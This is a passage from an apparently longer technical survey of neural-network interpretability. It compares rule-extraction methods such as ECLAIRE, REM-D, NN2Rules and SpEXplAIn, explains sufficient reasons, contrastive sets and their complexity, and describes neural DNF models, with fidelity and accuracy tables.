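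| Neutrinos | 94.6 ± 0.3%; 1,485 ± 132 | 87.3 ± 2.1%; 1,183 ± 1,417 | 86.4 ± 2.4%; 263 ± 298 | 94.1 ± 0.4%; 151 ± 8 |
| Letters (26 classes) | 55.7 ± 4.3%; 1,219 ± 71 | 4.0 ± 0.4%; 13,144 ± 10,369 | 4.1 ± 0.3%; 16,203 ± 11,208 | 60.3 ± 3.4%; 468 ± 10 |

The researchers chose each method's settings by its results on the test data, so all the fidelities are probably somewhat too high.

In the XOR task, the label depends on whether exactly one of the first two features is above 0.5, and eight other features are noise. C5 on its own found nothing and returned a rule with no conditions. ECLAIRE clearly benefited from the hidden layers here, and few of its rules tested the noise features. Still, four rules with two conditions each would describe the true pattern, and ECLAIRE needed 87. (The network itself had learned the pattern imperfectly, with an accuracy of 96.6%.)

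The average rule counts for REM-D and DeepRED can mislead. When the standard deviation is nearly twice the mean over only five folds, a single fold produced most of the rules, so a typical REM-D run on XOR probably produced far fewer than 3,337. Shams and colleagues had suggested that rule counts vary this much because some trained networks are more interpretable than others. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues reply that ECLAIRE's rule counts vary far less on the same tasks. They attribute the variation to the substitution step, because a small change in the data can change a tree a lot, and combining trees multiplies the differences.

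ECLAIRE did much better than the other two methods that use the internals of the network. But except on XOR, it never led C5 applied to the network's outputs by more than two percentage points, and it used two to ten times as many rules. On the neutrino data, it gained half a point of fidelity over C5 but used more than 1,300 additional rules.

On the letters, ECLAIRE did clearly worse than C5. With 26 classes, few examples satisfy any one premise, so the second tree must separate a few positives from thousands of negatives. Much of the failure was due to using C5 as the tree learner within ECLAIRE. With CART instead, ECLAIRE's fidelity rose to 85.3%, but it needed 3,706 rules with about 12 conditions each, some 46,000 in total. CART trained directly on the network's outputs reached 85.2% with 1,094 rules.

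### Rules for one patient

Shams and colleagues wanted rules that clinicians could use for individual patients. One of their networks uses the activity of 1,004 genes to distinguish the two most common types of breast tumour, invasive ductal (IDC) and invasive lobular (ILC). REM-D extracts rules for both types. A new patient's predicted tumour type is the one for which the patient satisfies more rules, and the satisfied rules serve as the explanation.

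Their example is a made-up patient with random gene values between 0 and 1. The rule set predicts IDC because four rules hold:

- CDH1 > 0.32 AND IMPAD1 > 0.48 AND PSMD7 > 0.58
- CDH1 > 0.25 AND TBPL1 > 0.4 AND IMPAD1 > 0.45
- CDH1 > 0.32 AND PSMD7 > 0.66
- GE_XPR1 > 0.56 AND CDH1 > 0.4 AND ARF1 > 0.2

All four rules require a fairly high value for CDH1. This fits earlier findings that the gene is less active in ILC tumours, and the pattern holds across the rule set. Every IDC rule that mentions CDH1 sets a lower limit, and close to 80% of the ILC rules that mention it set an upper limit. A clinician can check these limits, unlike the earlier conditions on unnamed neurons. The vote is harder to interpret because the first and third rules overlap heavily, so some of the same evidence counts twice.

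The average fidelity was 88.4%, so the rules and the network disagreed on about 39 of the 339 patients in a test fold. If the network had called the example tumour ILC, the same four rules would still hold, and the clinician would see the same explanation for IDC. Any ILC rules that held would be in the minority, and there might be none. The clinician couldn't detect the disagreement from the vote and would have to run the network as well and compare.

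Shams and colleagues propose replacing the network with the rule set. The explanation then always matches the prediction, but it no longer explains the network. The replacement lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 92.1% for receptor status, which helps determine treatment. For tumour type, accuracy was nearly unchanged (88.2% before and 88.6% after), but always answering IDC would have been right for 91% of the patients.

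The explanation also depends on which patients are in the training data. Across the five folds for tumour type, REM-D produced 155, 6, 137, 18 and 240 rules. The set of 240 rules had the lowest fidelity, 83.7%, while the set of six reached 89.1%.

### Exact rules, and the cases a network gets wrong

Lal and Mithal's NN2Rules avoids disagreement altogether by carrying exact rules forward from the inputs. It is related to the exact trees described earlier, but it works on features that take values from a fixed list. It attaches to each rule a linear function that gives the neuron's output wherever the rule holds, so a ReLU neuron's value never has to be reduced to a yes or no along the way.

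Their illustration is a network that judges whether a tomato is ripe from its colour and size. Both hidden neurons output 1 for a red tomato that is medium or big and 0 for any other, and the result is:

(red AND medium) OR (red AND big)

Combining the rules of several neurons could again multiply the number of rules. NN2Rules prevents this by listing the features in the same order in every rule. Two rules are then compatible only if one is the beginning of the other, as "red" is of "red AND small", and their combination is the longer rule. Two lists of n rules combine into at most 2n rules, whereas unrestricted rules could give n². However, because a rule cannot skip an earlier feature, one that depends only on size must be repeated for every colour.

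Lal and Mithal tested NN2Rules on networks with hidden layers of six and three neurons. It produced between 182 and 12,802 rules for the positive class alone. They also tried keeping only the rules that at least one training example satisfied, and compared the full and reduced rule sets with a decision tree trained on the network's outputs. They measured fidelity on all the test data and separately on the examples the network misclassified.

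| Data set | All rules | Rules kept | Kept rules: all data | Kept rules: errors | Tree: all data | Tree: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% | 94.9% | 85.5% |
| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% | 93.6% | 90.4% |
| Nursery admission | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% | 98.4% | 87.5% |
| Cars | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% | 95.1% | 38.5% |

The tree for the car data agreed with the network on 95.1% of all test examples but on only 38.5% of the network's mistakes. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only 13 mistakes, so the second figure is imprecise, but fidelity was lower on errors in every row. With only two classes, whenever a substitute disagrees with a mistaken network, the substitute is right. Its rules then give reasons for the correct answer, which doesn't help someone find out why the network failed. The full rule list matches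 the network on these cases too, but it is long.

### Work since 2025

Recent methods mostly avoid the merging step. *xDNN(ASP)* (Trieu and Son, 2026) learns trees between neighbouring layers, much as DeepRED does, but keeps the rules linked in a program written in answer set programming, a logic language in which a solver works out what follows from a set of rules. The rule with three conditions and four explanations for each takes 1 + 12 = 13 rules instead of 64. For a given input, the solver can derive the conditions that hold in the first hidden layer, then those in the next, and finally the class. This preserves an approximate trace of the path through the layers, which DeepRED loses by merging the rules and ECLAIRE loses by treating each layer separately.

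González and colleagues simplified the rules for "h > 0.5" and "h ≤ 0.5" separately, so an example could satisfy both or neither. Trieu and Son's program avoids this by learning rules for only one of the two conditions and defining the other as its absence. In their example, an XOR network with hidden layers of four and two neurons, one neuron in the last hidden layer determines the output, which is 0 if that neuron's value is at most −0.372 and 1 otherwise. The other neuron appears in no top-level rule, and Trieu and Son suggest using such findings to make networks smaller.

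Linked rules stay short for the same reason as the formulas Tseitin's transformation produces, and they have the same drawback for a human reader. Trieu and Son tested the system on two synthetic data sets, so it is not yet known how long the programs become on real data.

*Bern2Edge* (2026) derives candidate rules from the shapes of the network's activation functions instead of using trees between layers. These functions are built from Bernstein polynomials, and the network learns their shapes. This ties the rules' conditions more closely to what the neurons compute, but the method only works on networks that use such activations.

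Neither method shows that layer-by-layer extraction works for large networks. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025), which extracts rules from learned features, still describes DeepRED, ECLAIRE and a related method as typically limited to very small networks.

*Fidex and FidexGlo* (2025) extracts rules without examining the hidden layers. Fidex builds a rule for a single input, starting with no conditions and repeatedly adding the one that raises fidelity most, until the rule reaches a target fidelity or a maximum length. A fixed layer placed after the input rounds each feature to a limited number of steps, so the possible thresholds are known in advance. This keeps the computation manageable for convolutional networks. Fidex builds each rule from the input it explains, so the rule always covers that input. With REM-D, a patient may satisfy none of the rules for the network's answer.

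## The fewest input conditions that guarantee a prediction

A Fidex rule may also cover inputs that the network assigns to a different class. A stricter approach is to find a minimal set of the input's feature values that guarantees the class, whatever values the other features take.

### Sufficient reasons and contrastive sets

Suppose a classifier f assigns an input s to class c, and each feature has a domain, the set of values it may take. A set X of features is sufficient if fixing them at their values in s guarantees the class:

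for every input x in the domain: if xᵢ = sᵢ for all i in X, then f(x) = c

A *sufficient reason* is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. Other papers call it a prime-implicant or abductive explanation. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) proves that every decision has at least one sufficient reason and notes that some have very many.

A *contrastive set* is a minimal set Y of features whose change can alter the class while the others stay fixed:

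there is an input x in the domain with xᵢ = sᵢ for all i outside Y, and f(x) ≠ c

The formula f = (a AND b) OR c is true when a = b = c = 1. It remains true if c stays at 1, whatever a and b are, or if a and b both stay at 1, whatever c is. The sufficient reasons are therefore {c} and {a, b}. No single change makes f false, but changing c together with either a or b does, so the contrastive sets are {a, c} and {b, c}.

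| | Sets | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient reasons | {a, b} and {c} | DNF: (a AND b) OR c |
| Contrastive sets | {a, c} and {b, c} | CNF: (a OR c) AND (b OR c) |

Each family determines the other through its minimal hitting sets. A *hitting set* of a family is a set that shares at least one member with every set in the family. For example, the minimal hitting sets of {a, c} and {b, c} are {c} and {a, b}, whose own minimal hitting sets are {a, c} and {b, c}. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that this duality holds in general.

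A set of features is sufficient exactly when it shares at least one feature with every contrastive set. If a sufficient set shared no feature with some contrastive set, changing the features in that contrastive set could alter the class while the features that guarantee it stayed fixed, which is impossible. Conversely, if a set is not sufficient, some change to the other features alters the class, and the changed features include a contrastive set that shares no feature with the original set.

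The two formulas describe a single decision, and they equal f here only because the input satisfies every condition in f. For a = b = 1 and c = 0, the only sufficient reason is {a, b}, the contrastive sets are {a} and {b}, and both normal forms are "a AND b".

### The complete reason for one decision

Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, use the term *complete reason* for the formula behind one decision. Their example is a classifier that admits applicants who meet five requirements:

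- passed the entrance exam OR has good grades
- passed the entrance exam OR comes from a rich hometown
- passed the entrance exam OR has work experience
- is a first-time applicant OR comes from a rich hometown
- is a repeat applicant OR has good grades OR has work experience

Luna, a repeat applicant from a rich hometown, passed the exam and has good grades and work experience. To get the complete reason, delete the conditions that Luna doesn't meet, then drop any requirement that follows from another. The fourth requirement shrinks to "rich hometown", which makes the second redundant:

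(exam OR grades) AND (exam OR work) AND (hometown) AND (repeat OR grades OR work)

These four disjunctions are Luna's contrastive sets, and their minimal hitting sets are the sufficient reasons. Each sufficient reason combines hometown with one of four pairs: exam and grades, exam and work, exam and repeat, or grades and work. Hometown is in all four reasons because changing it alone would reverse the decision, so Darwiche and Ji call the decision biased.

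*On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) applies the same deletion to a tree's CNF to find all the contrastive sets of a decision in polynomial time. No similar method finds all the sufficient reasons in polynomial time. The path through the tree is not always a sufficient reason. For the patient with cholesterol of 250 and blood pressure of 130, the path had two conditions, but "blood pressure ≤ 140" alone was sufficient.

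Ignatiev and colleagues listed every sufficient reason and contrastive set for decisions made by ensembles of decision trees on six data sets. In the German credit data, a decision had on average 59 sufficient reasons and 67 contrastive sets. Someone who sees only one sufficient reason may therefore miss most of the ways the input's features guaranteed the prediction. Contrastive sets were usually smaller than sufficient reasons, and many had a single feature.

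### How a sufficient reason differs from a trace

A path trace records neuron states, while a sufficient reason mentions only input features. A small network from a 2026 survey by Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, makes the difference visible. Its three inputs each range from 0 to 4, and it has two hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₃)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃)

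The network predicts class 1 if h₁ ≥ 4h₂, and class 2 otherwise. At (1, 1, 3), h₁ is 5 and h₂ is 0, so the network predicts class 1. One sufficient reason is {x₁, x₃}, because when x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 3, h₂ is 0 for every x₂ up to 4.

At (0.5, 1, 3), {x₁, x₃} is again a sufficient reason, but here the second neuron turns on when x₂ exceeds 3.5, which changes the activation signature without changing the class. A sufficient reason can therefore span several signatures, though it may cover only a small part of each signature's region.

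### Freeing one feature at a time

The standard way to find a sufficient reason is a deletion algorithm:

1. Fix every feature at its value in the input.
2. Free one feature and ask a solver whether any input that agrees on the remaining fixed features gets another class.
3. If such an input exists, fix the feature again. If not, leave it free.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the other features.

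One pass through the features is enough. A feature that was necessary when it was tested stays necessary, because freeing more features afterwards only adds ways for the class to change. Gopinath and colleagues derived their minimal assignments for the aircraft network in the same way, except that the solver checked a layer rule instead of the class.

The result depends on the order in which the features are tried. For f = (a AND b) OR c with a, b and c all true, trying a, then b, then c frees a and b and leaves {c}, while trying c first leaves {a, b}. Both sets are minimal, but only {c} is the smallest. Implementations therefore often start with the features that seem least important.

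Testing features one at a time takes 784 solver calls for an image with 784 pixels. According to the survey by Kolárik and colleagues, binary search over groups of features takes roughly k log m calls, where m is the number of features and k is the size of the largest sufficient reason, so it helps only if sufficient reasons are short. The tool VeriX+, from *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024), uses this kind of batch testing and lets users balance the length of an explanation against the time needed to compute it.

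Contrastive sets also reduce the number of calls. If changing one feature alone can alter the class, that feature belongs to every sufficient reason and needs no test. If a contrastive set has two features and the algorithm frees one, it must keep the other. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) also uses contrastive sets to find the smallest sufficient reason, which is the smallest set that contains at least one feature from every contrastive set. Finding it is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case, but modern solvers can often find it faster than a direct search.

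### How hard the questions are

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares three kinds of model with yes/no features. The decision diagrams in the table generalise decision trees.

| Question about one input | Decision diagram | Single neuron | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features alter the output? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
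| Is this set of features sufficient? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most k features? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With these features fixed, how many inputs get output 1? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The deletion algorithm solves the problem in the second row at every step. The problem in the third row is probably even harder for networks, since researchers believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would stay hard even for a machine that could solve any NP problem in one step. The #P-complete problems in the last row involve counting solutions, which researchers also believe is harder than finding one.

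Finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard even for decision diagrams, so a model that people can read may still have short explanations that are difficult to find. Barceló and colleagues use the results in the table to rank models by interpretability, but they don't claim that this ranking captures the right notion of interpretability. The results are for the worst case, and the problem may be much easier for a particular trained network.

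### From fixed values to regions

With continuous features, a sufficient reason can guarantee the class for almost none of the possible inputs. In the three-input network, fixing x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 3 leaves only a line through the cube of possible inputs, and a line has no volume. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) widens each fixed value to a set of values while keeping the class guaranteed. The hitting-set duality still holds for these widened explanations.

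The order of widening also matters. Widening the range of x₁ as far as possible and then that of x₃ gives x₁ ≥ 1/6 AND x₃ ≥ 3, which covers 24% of the cube. Starting with x₃ gives x₁ ≥ 1 AND x₃ ≥ 2, which covers 38%.

These ranges treat each feature separately. Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, remove that restriction. Their *space explanation* is any formula φ over the inputs that guarantees the class:

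for every input x in the domain: if φ(x) is true, then f(x) = c

The definition is broad enough to include sufficient reasons, ranges, exact traces written as input inequalities, and whole class formulas. For the input (1, 1, 3), they compare as follows:

| Explanation | Formula | Share of the cube |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient reason | x₁ = 1 AND x₃ = 3 | 0% |
| Ranges | 1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 4 AND 3 ≤ x₃ ≤ 4 | 19% |
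| Combined condition | x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4 | 50% |
| Trace | 2x₁ + x₃ > 0 AND x₂ ≤ x₁ + x₃ | 83% |
| Class formula | 6x₁ + 5x₃ ≥ 4x₂ | 91% |

The tool SpEXplAIn finds such formulas by *Craig interpolation*. It gives a solver two statements that cannot both be true. The first is that the input features have their exact values, and the second is that the network outputs some class other than c. An interpolation algorithm then extracts a formula from the solver's proof of the contradiction. This formula follows from the first statement, contradicts the second, and contains only the variables they share, which are the input features.

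For the small network, a single proof could replace the feature-by-feature search. Class 2 requires h₂ > 0, which means x₂ > x₁ + x₃. Since x₂ is at most 4, class 2 requires x₁ + x₃ < 4. At (1, 1, 3) this sum is exactly 4, so class 2 is impossible there. The proof uses only the sum of x₁ and x₃, so their exact values can be relaxed to x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4.

### SpEXplAIn's tests

Labbaf and colleagues tested the tool on a heart-attack classifier with 13 features and one hidden layer of 50 neurons. The averages below are per patient:

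| Explanation | Features free to vary | Conditions | Solver calls | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient reason | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 s |
| Sufficient reason widened to ranges | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 s |
| Space explanation | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 s |

"Free to vary" includes features that can move only a little, so the first column doesn't measure the size of the regions. Labbaf and colleagues also checked whether the space explanations contained the range explanations, and consistently found that neither contained the other. To get a region certain to be larger, they had to generalise the ranges, which took 2.53 seconds and gave 63.5 conditions.

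Removing every unnecessary condition shortened one interpolation algorithm's formulas from an average of 51 conditions to 3.8, but raised the running time from 0.04 to 16.8 seconds. Each remaining condition can still combine many features, so a formula with about four conditions may be harder to read than eight fixed values.

For an MNIST network with 200 hidden neurons, most algorithms produced 209 conditions in about ten seconds, but one produced over 67,000. Removing the unnecessary conditions exceeded the two-hour time limit for 50 images.

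SpEXplAIn can also vary two chosen features while keeping the rest at the patient's values, so that the result can be plotted. In one such plot, the predicted risk was high for greater age and *lower* blood pressure. Labbaf and colleagues cite this as an example of a relation that resembles the real world, yet doctors usually treat high blood pressure as the danger. The formula is proven to hold for the network near one patient, but it could just as well expose a flaw in what the network learned.

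The researchers compared SpEXplAIn with VeriX, the predecessor of VeriX+, on digits enlarged from 10 × 10 to 50 × 50 pixels. VeriX's running time rose steeply because it makes one call per pixel, while SpEXplAIn's stayed fairly stable. Adding hidden layers slowed SpEXplAIn more than VeriX.

### Using neuron states to guide the search

The direct encoding handles deep networks poorly because it turns each neuron into an if-then-else expression, so the cases the solver must consider multiply across layers. The 2026 method by Kolárik and colleagues addresses this weakness by using neuron states to guide the solver or by fixing those states.

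Guiding adds an optional variable for each neuron's observed state, and the solver tries these variables first, layer by layer. Because they are optional, they change only the order of the search, not whether the formula has a solution.

Fixing simplifies the network by replacing the if-then-else expression with the observed case. Kolárik and colleagues prove that the explanation is also correct for the original network, because the simplified and original networks compute the same outputs wherever the inequalities added to the explanation hold.

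In the three-input example, fixing both neurons at their states for (1, 1, 3) leaves h₂ at zero. Class 2 would then require 2x₁ + x₃ < 0, which is impossible in the cube, so the two added inequalities guarantee class 1 by themselves. They are the trace from the table, which covers 83% of the cube, compared with 50% for x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4. Fixing neurons can therefore lead to a larger explanation, as it did in the heart-attack networks.

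The mixed strategy uses projected gradient descent, a standard attack, to find a small change to the input that alters the predicted class. It leaves the neurons that this change switches unfixed, since they may matter at the nearby boundary between classes.

The researchers explained 100 inputs from each of five data sets: digits, small photographs, traffic signs and two medical sets. Fixing every neuron was the fastest strategy on the medical data and the traffic signs, but it ran out of time on deeper networks for digits and photographs. VeriX was much slower on images but slightly faster than all the new strategies on the heart-attack data. The researchers could not get VeriX+ to run on most of their tests, so the comparison does not include its faster search.

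VeriX's explanations took up a few kilobytes, while the new ones could take up hundreds of megabytes, depending on the network and the input.

### Rules that probably hold

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) drops the guarantee in order to find short rules for any classifier. An anchor is a conjunction of conditions that the input satisfies. If the input is randomly altered but still meets these conditions, its class should stay the same at least a chosen share of the time, such as 95%. The method estimates how often this happens by sampling, so it needs only the network's outputs, not a solver.

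The share depends on how one samples. For f = (a AND b) OR c, suppose each feature is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. The condition "a" alone then gives f = 1 in 75% of cases, so it is not a 95% anchor. If c is instead 1 in 95% of samples, the share rises to 97.5%, but a rule with no conditions is then right in 96.25% of cases. An anchor can therefore pass its threshold without identifying anything important about the input.

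When feature values are independent and equally likely, computing the exact share amounts to the counting problem in the complexity table, which is #P-complete for networks. Sampling avoids the exact count but can miss rare exceptions. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) similarly relaxes sufficient reasons to sets of features that produce the class with at least a given probability. It also defines sets of features whose change is likely enough to alter the class, and proves a probabilistic version of the duality.

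The survey by Kolárik and colleagues reports that, for images, VeriX's explanations used fewer pixels than those of Anchors but took much longer to compute. One might expect VeriX to need more pixels, since it gives a guarantee and Anchors only an estimate. It may need fewer because it can limit its guarantee to small changes around the input.

### Inputs that never occur

An obvious objection to sufficient reasons is that they must hold even for inputs nobody will ever see. When a solver frees half the pixels of a digit, the prediction must hold for every way of filling them in, and nearly all the resulting images are noise. A network's predictions on noise can be arbitrary, so the explanation may need extra pixels just to rule such images out.

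In the two-input network of Gopinath and colleagues, the sufficient reasons for a prediction depend on the domain. If both features can take any value, the only sufficient reason at (1, −1) consists of both features, which restates the input. If x₁ can only range from 0 to 1, x₂ = −1 is sufficient by itself.

Setting such bounds is one reply. The survey by Kolárik and colleagues assumes them throughout, on the grounds that training data cover a finite range and a network is unpredictable far outside it. Bounds on separate features still allow impossible combinations, which a solver could exclude with further constraints. For example, if every realistic input with a also had b, {a} would become sufficient for f = (a AND b) OR c. This works when someone can write down the constraints, such as which answers on a form exclude others, but nobody has a formula for what counts as a realistic photograph.

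Another approach is to guarantee the class only within a set distance of the input. VeriX limits how much each feature can change, for instance to 5% of its range. This excludes most of the noise images, but the explanation no longer covers realistic inputs farther away, such as the same digit in different handwriting.

The objection is also weaker for sufficient reasons than for contrastive sets. A guarantee over all inputs still holds for the realistic ones, so at worst the explanation is longer than necessary. But a contrastive set may depend on a change that could never happen, which would mislead anyone trying to get a different decision.

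Even so, an unrealistic change can expose a real fault. Ignatiev and colleagues trained an ensemble of trees to tell handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. Changing a single pixel in one handwritten 6 could alter the prediction, and many of the pixels that had this effect were near the edge of the image. The image generator sometimes left grey pixels there, and the classifier had learned to treat them as a sign that a digit was computer-generated.

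## Networks built from logical units

The methods covered so far start from a trained network and search for formulas that describe it. The alternative is to train a network whose units already behave like AND and OR, then read the formula from its weights.

### Soft AND and OR units

In a neural DNF model, a layer of soft AND units feeds a layer of soft OR units. The design comes from *pix2rule* (2021). Each input lies between −1 (false) and 1 (true), and values in between stand for degrees of belief. A unit with weights w₁, …, wₙ computes:

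y = tanh(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + β), where β = δ(max|wᵢ| − Σ|wᵢ|)

The tanh function maps the sum to a value between −1 and 1, and an output above zero counts as true. The unit computes AND when δ is 1 and OR when δ is −1.

Baugh, Perreault and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models*, give an AND unit with weights 6, 0, 0 and −6 as an example. Its β is 6 − 12 = −6. If a₁ is true and a₄ is false, the sum is 6 + 6 − 6 = 6, so the unit is true. If either condition fails, the sum is −6 or lower. The unit therefore computes "a₁ AND NOT a₄". An OR unit with weights 0, −6 and 6 on the AND units c₁, c₂ and c₃ computes "NOT c₂ OR c₃". (A negated conjunction is an OR of negated conditions, so the whole formula is still a DNF.)

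Continuous features must first be converted into yes/no conditions. In Baugh and colleagues' method, the network learns a threshold t for a feature x and feeds tanh((x − t)/T) to the AND units. Lowering T during training pushes this value towards −1 or 1, and the condition is written as "x > t".

The translation is exact if every weight is −6, 0 or 6 and every input is fully true or false. *Neural DNF-MT* (2025) uses the same units to learn readable policies for acting in an environment. To push weights toward these values, it adds a training penalty of |w| · |6 − |w||, which is zero only at −6, 0 and 6, but many weights still end up at other values.

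### When one unit learns several conjunctions

The older remedy is thresholding, which sets every weight no larger than a chosen cut-off to 0 and the rest to 6 or −6. This changes the predictions of units that have learned more than one conjunction. Baugh and colleagues call these units *entangled*.

Their example has the weights −6, −2, −2, 2 and −6. Rearranging the equation shows that an AND unit is true when the weights of the failed conditions, ignoring signs, add up to less than half the largest weight. Here the limit is 3. So a₁ and a₅ must both be false, but one of the three conditions with weight 2 may fail:

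(NOT a₁ AND NOT a₅ AND NOT a₂ AND NOT a₃) OR
(NOT a₁ AND NOT a₅ AND NOT a₂ AND a₄) OR
(NOT a₁ AND NOT a₅ AND NOT a₃ AND a₄)

Four of the 32 possible inputs satisfy this formula, but no cut-off gives a conjunction that accepts exactly those four. A cut-off below 2 keeps all five conditions in a single conjunction, which accepts only one of the four. A higher cut-off leaves "NOT a₁ AND NOT a₅", which accepts all four and another four that the unit rejects.

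The disentanglement method of Baugh and colleagues splits the unit instead:

1. Mark the conditions whose weights are below half the largest weight. Only these can ever fail while the unit is true.
2. Find every set of marked conditions whose weights add up to less than half the largest weight, and keep the sets that cannot grow any further.
3. For each set, create a new AND unit from the remaining conditions, with weights of 6 or −6, and connect it to the same OR unit.

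In the example, each of the three small weights forms a set by itself, which produces the three conjunctions above. Baugh and colleagues prove that the new units together match the old one on every true/false input. The search time can grow exponentially with the number of inputs a unit uses.

The OR layer still needs thresholding, because the trained AND units do not output exactly −1 or 1. Suppose an OR unit gives weights of 3.43 and 1.28 to two AND units whose outputs are −0.52 and 0.54. Its sum is 0.17, so the OR unit is true. Rounding the two outputs to −1 and 1 lowers the sum to −0.87 and makes the OR unit false, even though the truth values of the AND units stay the same.

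The table shows how much each translation lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. The last column gives the score of the best conventional model that Baugh and colleagues trained for comparison.

| Task | F1 of the network | Loss from thresholding | Loss from disentangling | Best conventional model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monk (logic puzzle) | 1.000 | 0.076 | 0.008 | 1.000 |
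| Mushrooms | 1.000 | 0.316 | 0.029 | 1.000 |
| Diabetes survey | 0.882 | 0.031 | 0.021 | 0.896 |
| Yeast genes | 1.000 | 0.159 | 0.007 | 1.000 |
| Cars | 0.963 | 0.122 | 0.027 | 0.959 |
| Forest cover | 0.859 | 0.036 | 0.043 | 0.942 |

Disentangling lost less performance than thresholding on nine of the ten tasks. The exception was forest cover, where a small conventional network supplied the inputs to the AND units. Those inputs need not be exactly true or false, so the proof does not apply. The conditions are also hard to interpret.

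Other designs have the same problem. *Logic of Hypotheses* (2025) compared several learnable AND/OR networks on grids of handwritten digits that stood for X, O and blank. One of them, DLN, performed about as well as the proposed CNF network but failed once the researchers rounded its units to true or false.

A layer called TELL does not require a choice between AND and OR. In AIhub's *TELL* (2025), the layer's developer, Alessio Ragno, describes extracting formulas from its units much as KT does from ordinary neurons, by searching for combinations of true inputs that switch a unit on. For example, a unit with weights of 5, 2 and 2 and a bias of −2.5 represents x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃). Unlike ordinary neurons, TELL's units can have only positive weights.

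### Choosing the rules with an integer program

Pammer and colleagues avoid translation by allowing only two weights, 0 and 1. A weight of 1 means that a condition belongs to a conjunction. Gradient descent, the usual training method, requires weights that can change gradually, so Pammer and colleagues use mixed integer linear programming instead. This method minimises a linear function under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers.

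For n training examples, m features and a fixed number of conjunctions, the solver minimises:

(number of errors) + α · √(n/m) · (number of conditions used)

The constraints make the error count follow the logic of a DNF. The parameter α sets the penalty for each condition. With 1,024 examples, 10 features and the paper's value of α = 0.06, one condition adds the same penalty as 0.6 errors. Adding a condition therefore reduces the total penalty if it corrects at least one example, while a new rule with two conditions must correct at least two.

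On nine standard data sets, the average accuracy was 99.0%, compared with 97.5% for a DNF learner based on a logic solver, 97.3% for the decision-tree learner CART and 94.3% for the rule learner RIPPER. Pammer and colleagues give an explicit formula for the trade-off between accuracy and rule length, but they used one value of α throughout and report no rule sizes. Their results therefore do not show how much accuracy a shorter rule set would lose.

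The solver performed poorly on a census data set of more than 48,000 people, where the task is to predict high income. After 15 minutes its accuracy was 76.07%, the same as a formula that never predicts high income. After two hours it was 80.28%. Starting from RIPPER's rules gave 85.17% in the same time, and also removing 70% of the connections that RIPPER had not used gave 85.52%.

### One conjunction for one sample

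In *Neural Reasoning Networks* (2025), Carrow, Erwin and colleagues allow the formula for the whole network to be complicated and simplify it for each sample. Their networks alternate layers of AND and OR units whose values lie between 0 and 1. With the usual bias of 1, an AND unit starts at 1 and, for each input, subtracts the input's weight multiplied by the difference between 1 and the input. Inputs of 0.9 and 0.8 with weights of 1 give 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7. A negative weight negates the input.

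To explain a prediction, the algorithm starts at the output and calculates the value that each input to a unit must reach for the unit to keep its value. It follows only the inputs that reach their required values. It then moves negations down to the individual conditions, drops the alternatives that are false for the sample, and merges thresholds on the same feature, so that "x > a AND x > b" becomes "x > the larger of a and b". The remaining conditions are all true for the sample, so the algorithm joins them with AND.

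Take a made-up formula for an expensive house:

(rooms > 6 AND income > 3) OR (rooms > 7) OR (latitude > 38)

For a house with 7.5 rooms, an income of 4 and a latitude of 34, the third alternative is false and drops out. The other two merge into "rooms > 7 AND income > 3". This is correct but longer than necessary, because "rooms > 7" alone guarantees the prediction. The method reports every true alternative rather than searching for a sufficient reason.

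The same thing may be happening in the published example, which explains why the network put one Californian district above the median house price:

- average bedrooms between 1.053 and 1.114
- average rooms above 6.986
- average occupancy between 3.001 and 7.886
- house age between 16.5 and 26.5
- latitude at most 34.45
- longitude between −118.035 and −117.635
- median income between 5.349 and 6.091
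- population at most 656

Carrow and colleagues report that their explanations match intuition about house prices. A high income and many rooms fit that intuition, but it is hard to see why an income *below* 6.091 would support a high price. The list also uses all eight features in the data.

The longer 2024 version of *Neural Reasoning Networks* shortens such lists by leaving out the low-weight parts of the network. Keeping the top half by weight reduced one explanation from eight conditions to four: occupancy at most 2.97, more than 6.06 rooms, latitude at most 34.475 and income above 4.99. The shorter list is much easier to read, but the four conditions are not guaranteed to imply the prediction. The formula for the whole class is still long with only the top 10% of the logic by weight, listing dozens of alternatives and filling most of a page.

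Explanations averaged 14.8 rules across the test data sets. Carrow and colleagues call this 31% smaller than the 21.3 importance scores that other methods produce, but a rule with two limits takes more reading than a single score. They also checked whether disturbing the features that mattered most in the explanations hurt the network most. The rank correlation was 0.80, about the same as SHAP's 0.79 on a random forest. This check does not test whether other samples that satisfy the conjunction get the same class.

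### Units with only two outputs

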